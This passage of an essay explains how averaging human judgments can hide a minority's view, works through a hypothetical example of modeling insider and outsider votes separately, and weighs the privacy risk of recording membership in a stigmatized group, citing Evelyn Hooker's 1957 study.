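Averages can hide a minority's view even when its members take part. Suppose 5,000 people judge the funeral watchers, and 100 of them are watchers themselves. Outsiders say "not genuine" about a contented watcher 80 percent of the time, and insiders say it 5 percent of the time. The overall figure is 78.5 percent, only 1.5 points lower than it would be without the insiders. Modeling the two groups separately would show that the people with the most experience of the habit usually disagree with outsiders.

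Such a system could also learn how far to trust each group. For example, it might assign a "not genuine" vote a ratio of 1.125 from an outsider and 3 from an insider. But it could learn this only from cases where the answer is already fairly clear, such as people who accepted help and were glad a year later. Without such cases, the system could detect that the groups disagree but could not determine which is right, because the votes on the funeral watchers, with cheerful insiders and alarmed outsiders, could look just like the votes on Jonestown.

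Datasets that record who gave each answer let researchers build these models and test how well they predict each group's verdicts. Small groups are harder to model because random samples include few of their members. If ten randomly chosen observers judge each funeral watcher, only about one case in five will include an insider, so researchers would have to recruit insiders deliberately and ask each of them for many judgments. They would also have to decide in advance which groups to model, and they may not think of the one that matters. In 1957, for example, few researchers would have thought to separate psychiatrists who knew gay men socially from those who met them only as patients.

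Recording who belongs to a despised minority puts those people in danger. One of the men in Hooker's study had taught college for many years when the police caught him with another man in what they considered suspicious circumstances, and his career was over within minutes. He could take part in the study because he trusted Hooker to keep his secret. A company that wanted the same information for an AI system would have to earn the same trust from people with a great deal to lose. Where people can still lose their jobs or their freedom over a practice, designers may have to accept a less accurate model of what those people think rather than keep a list of who they are.
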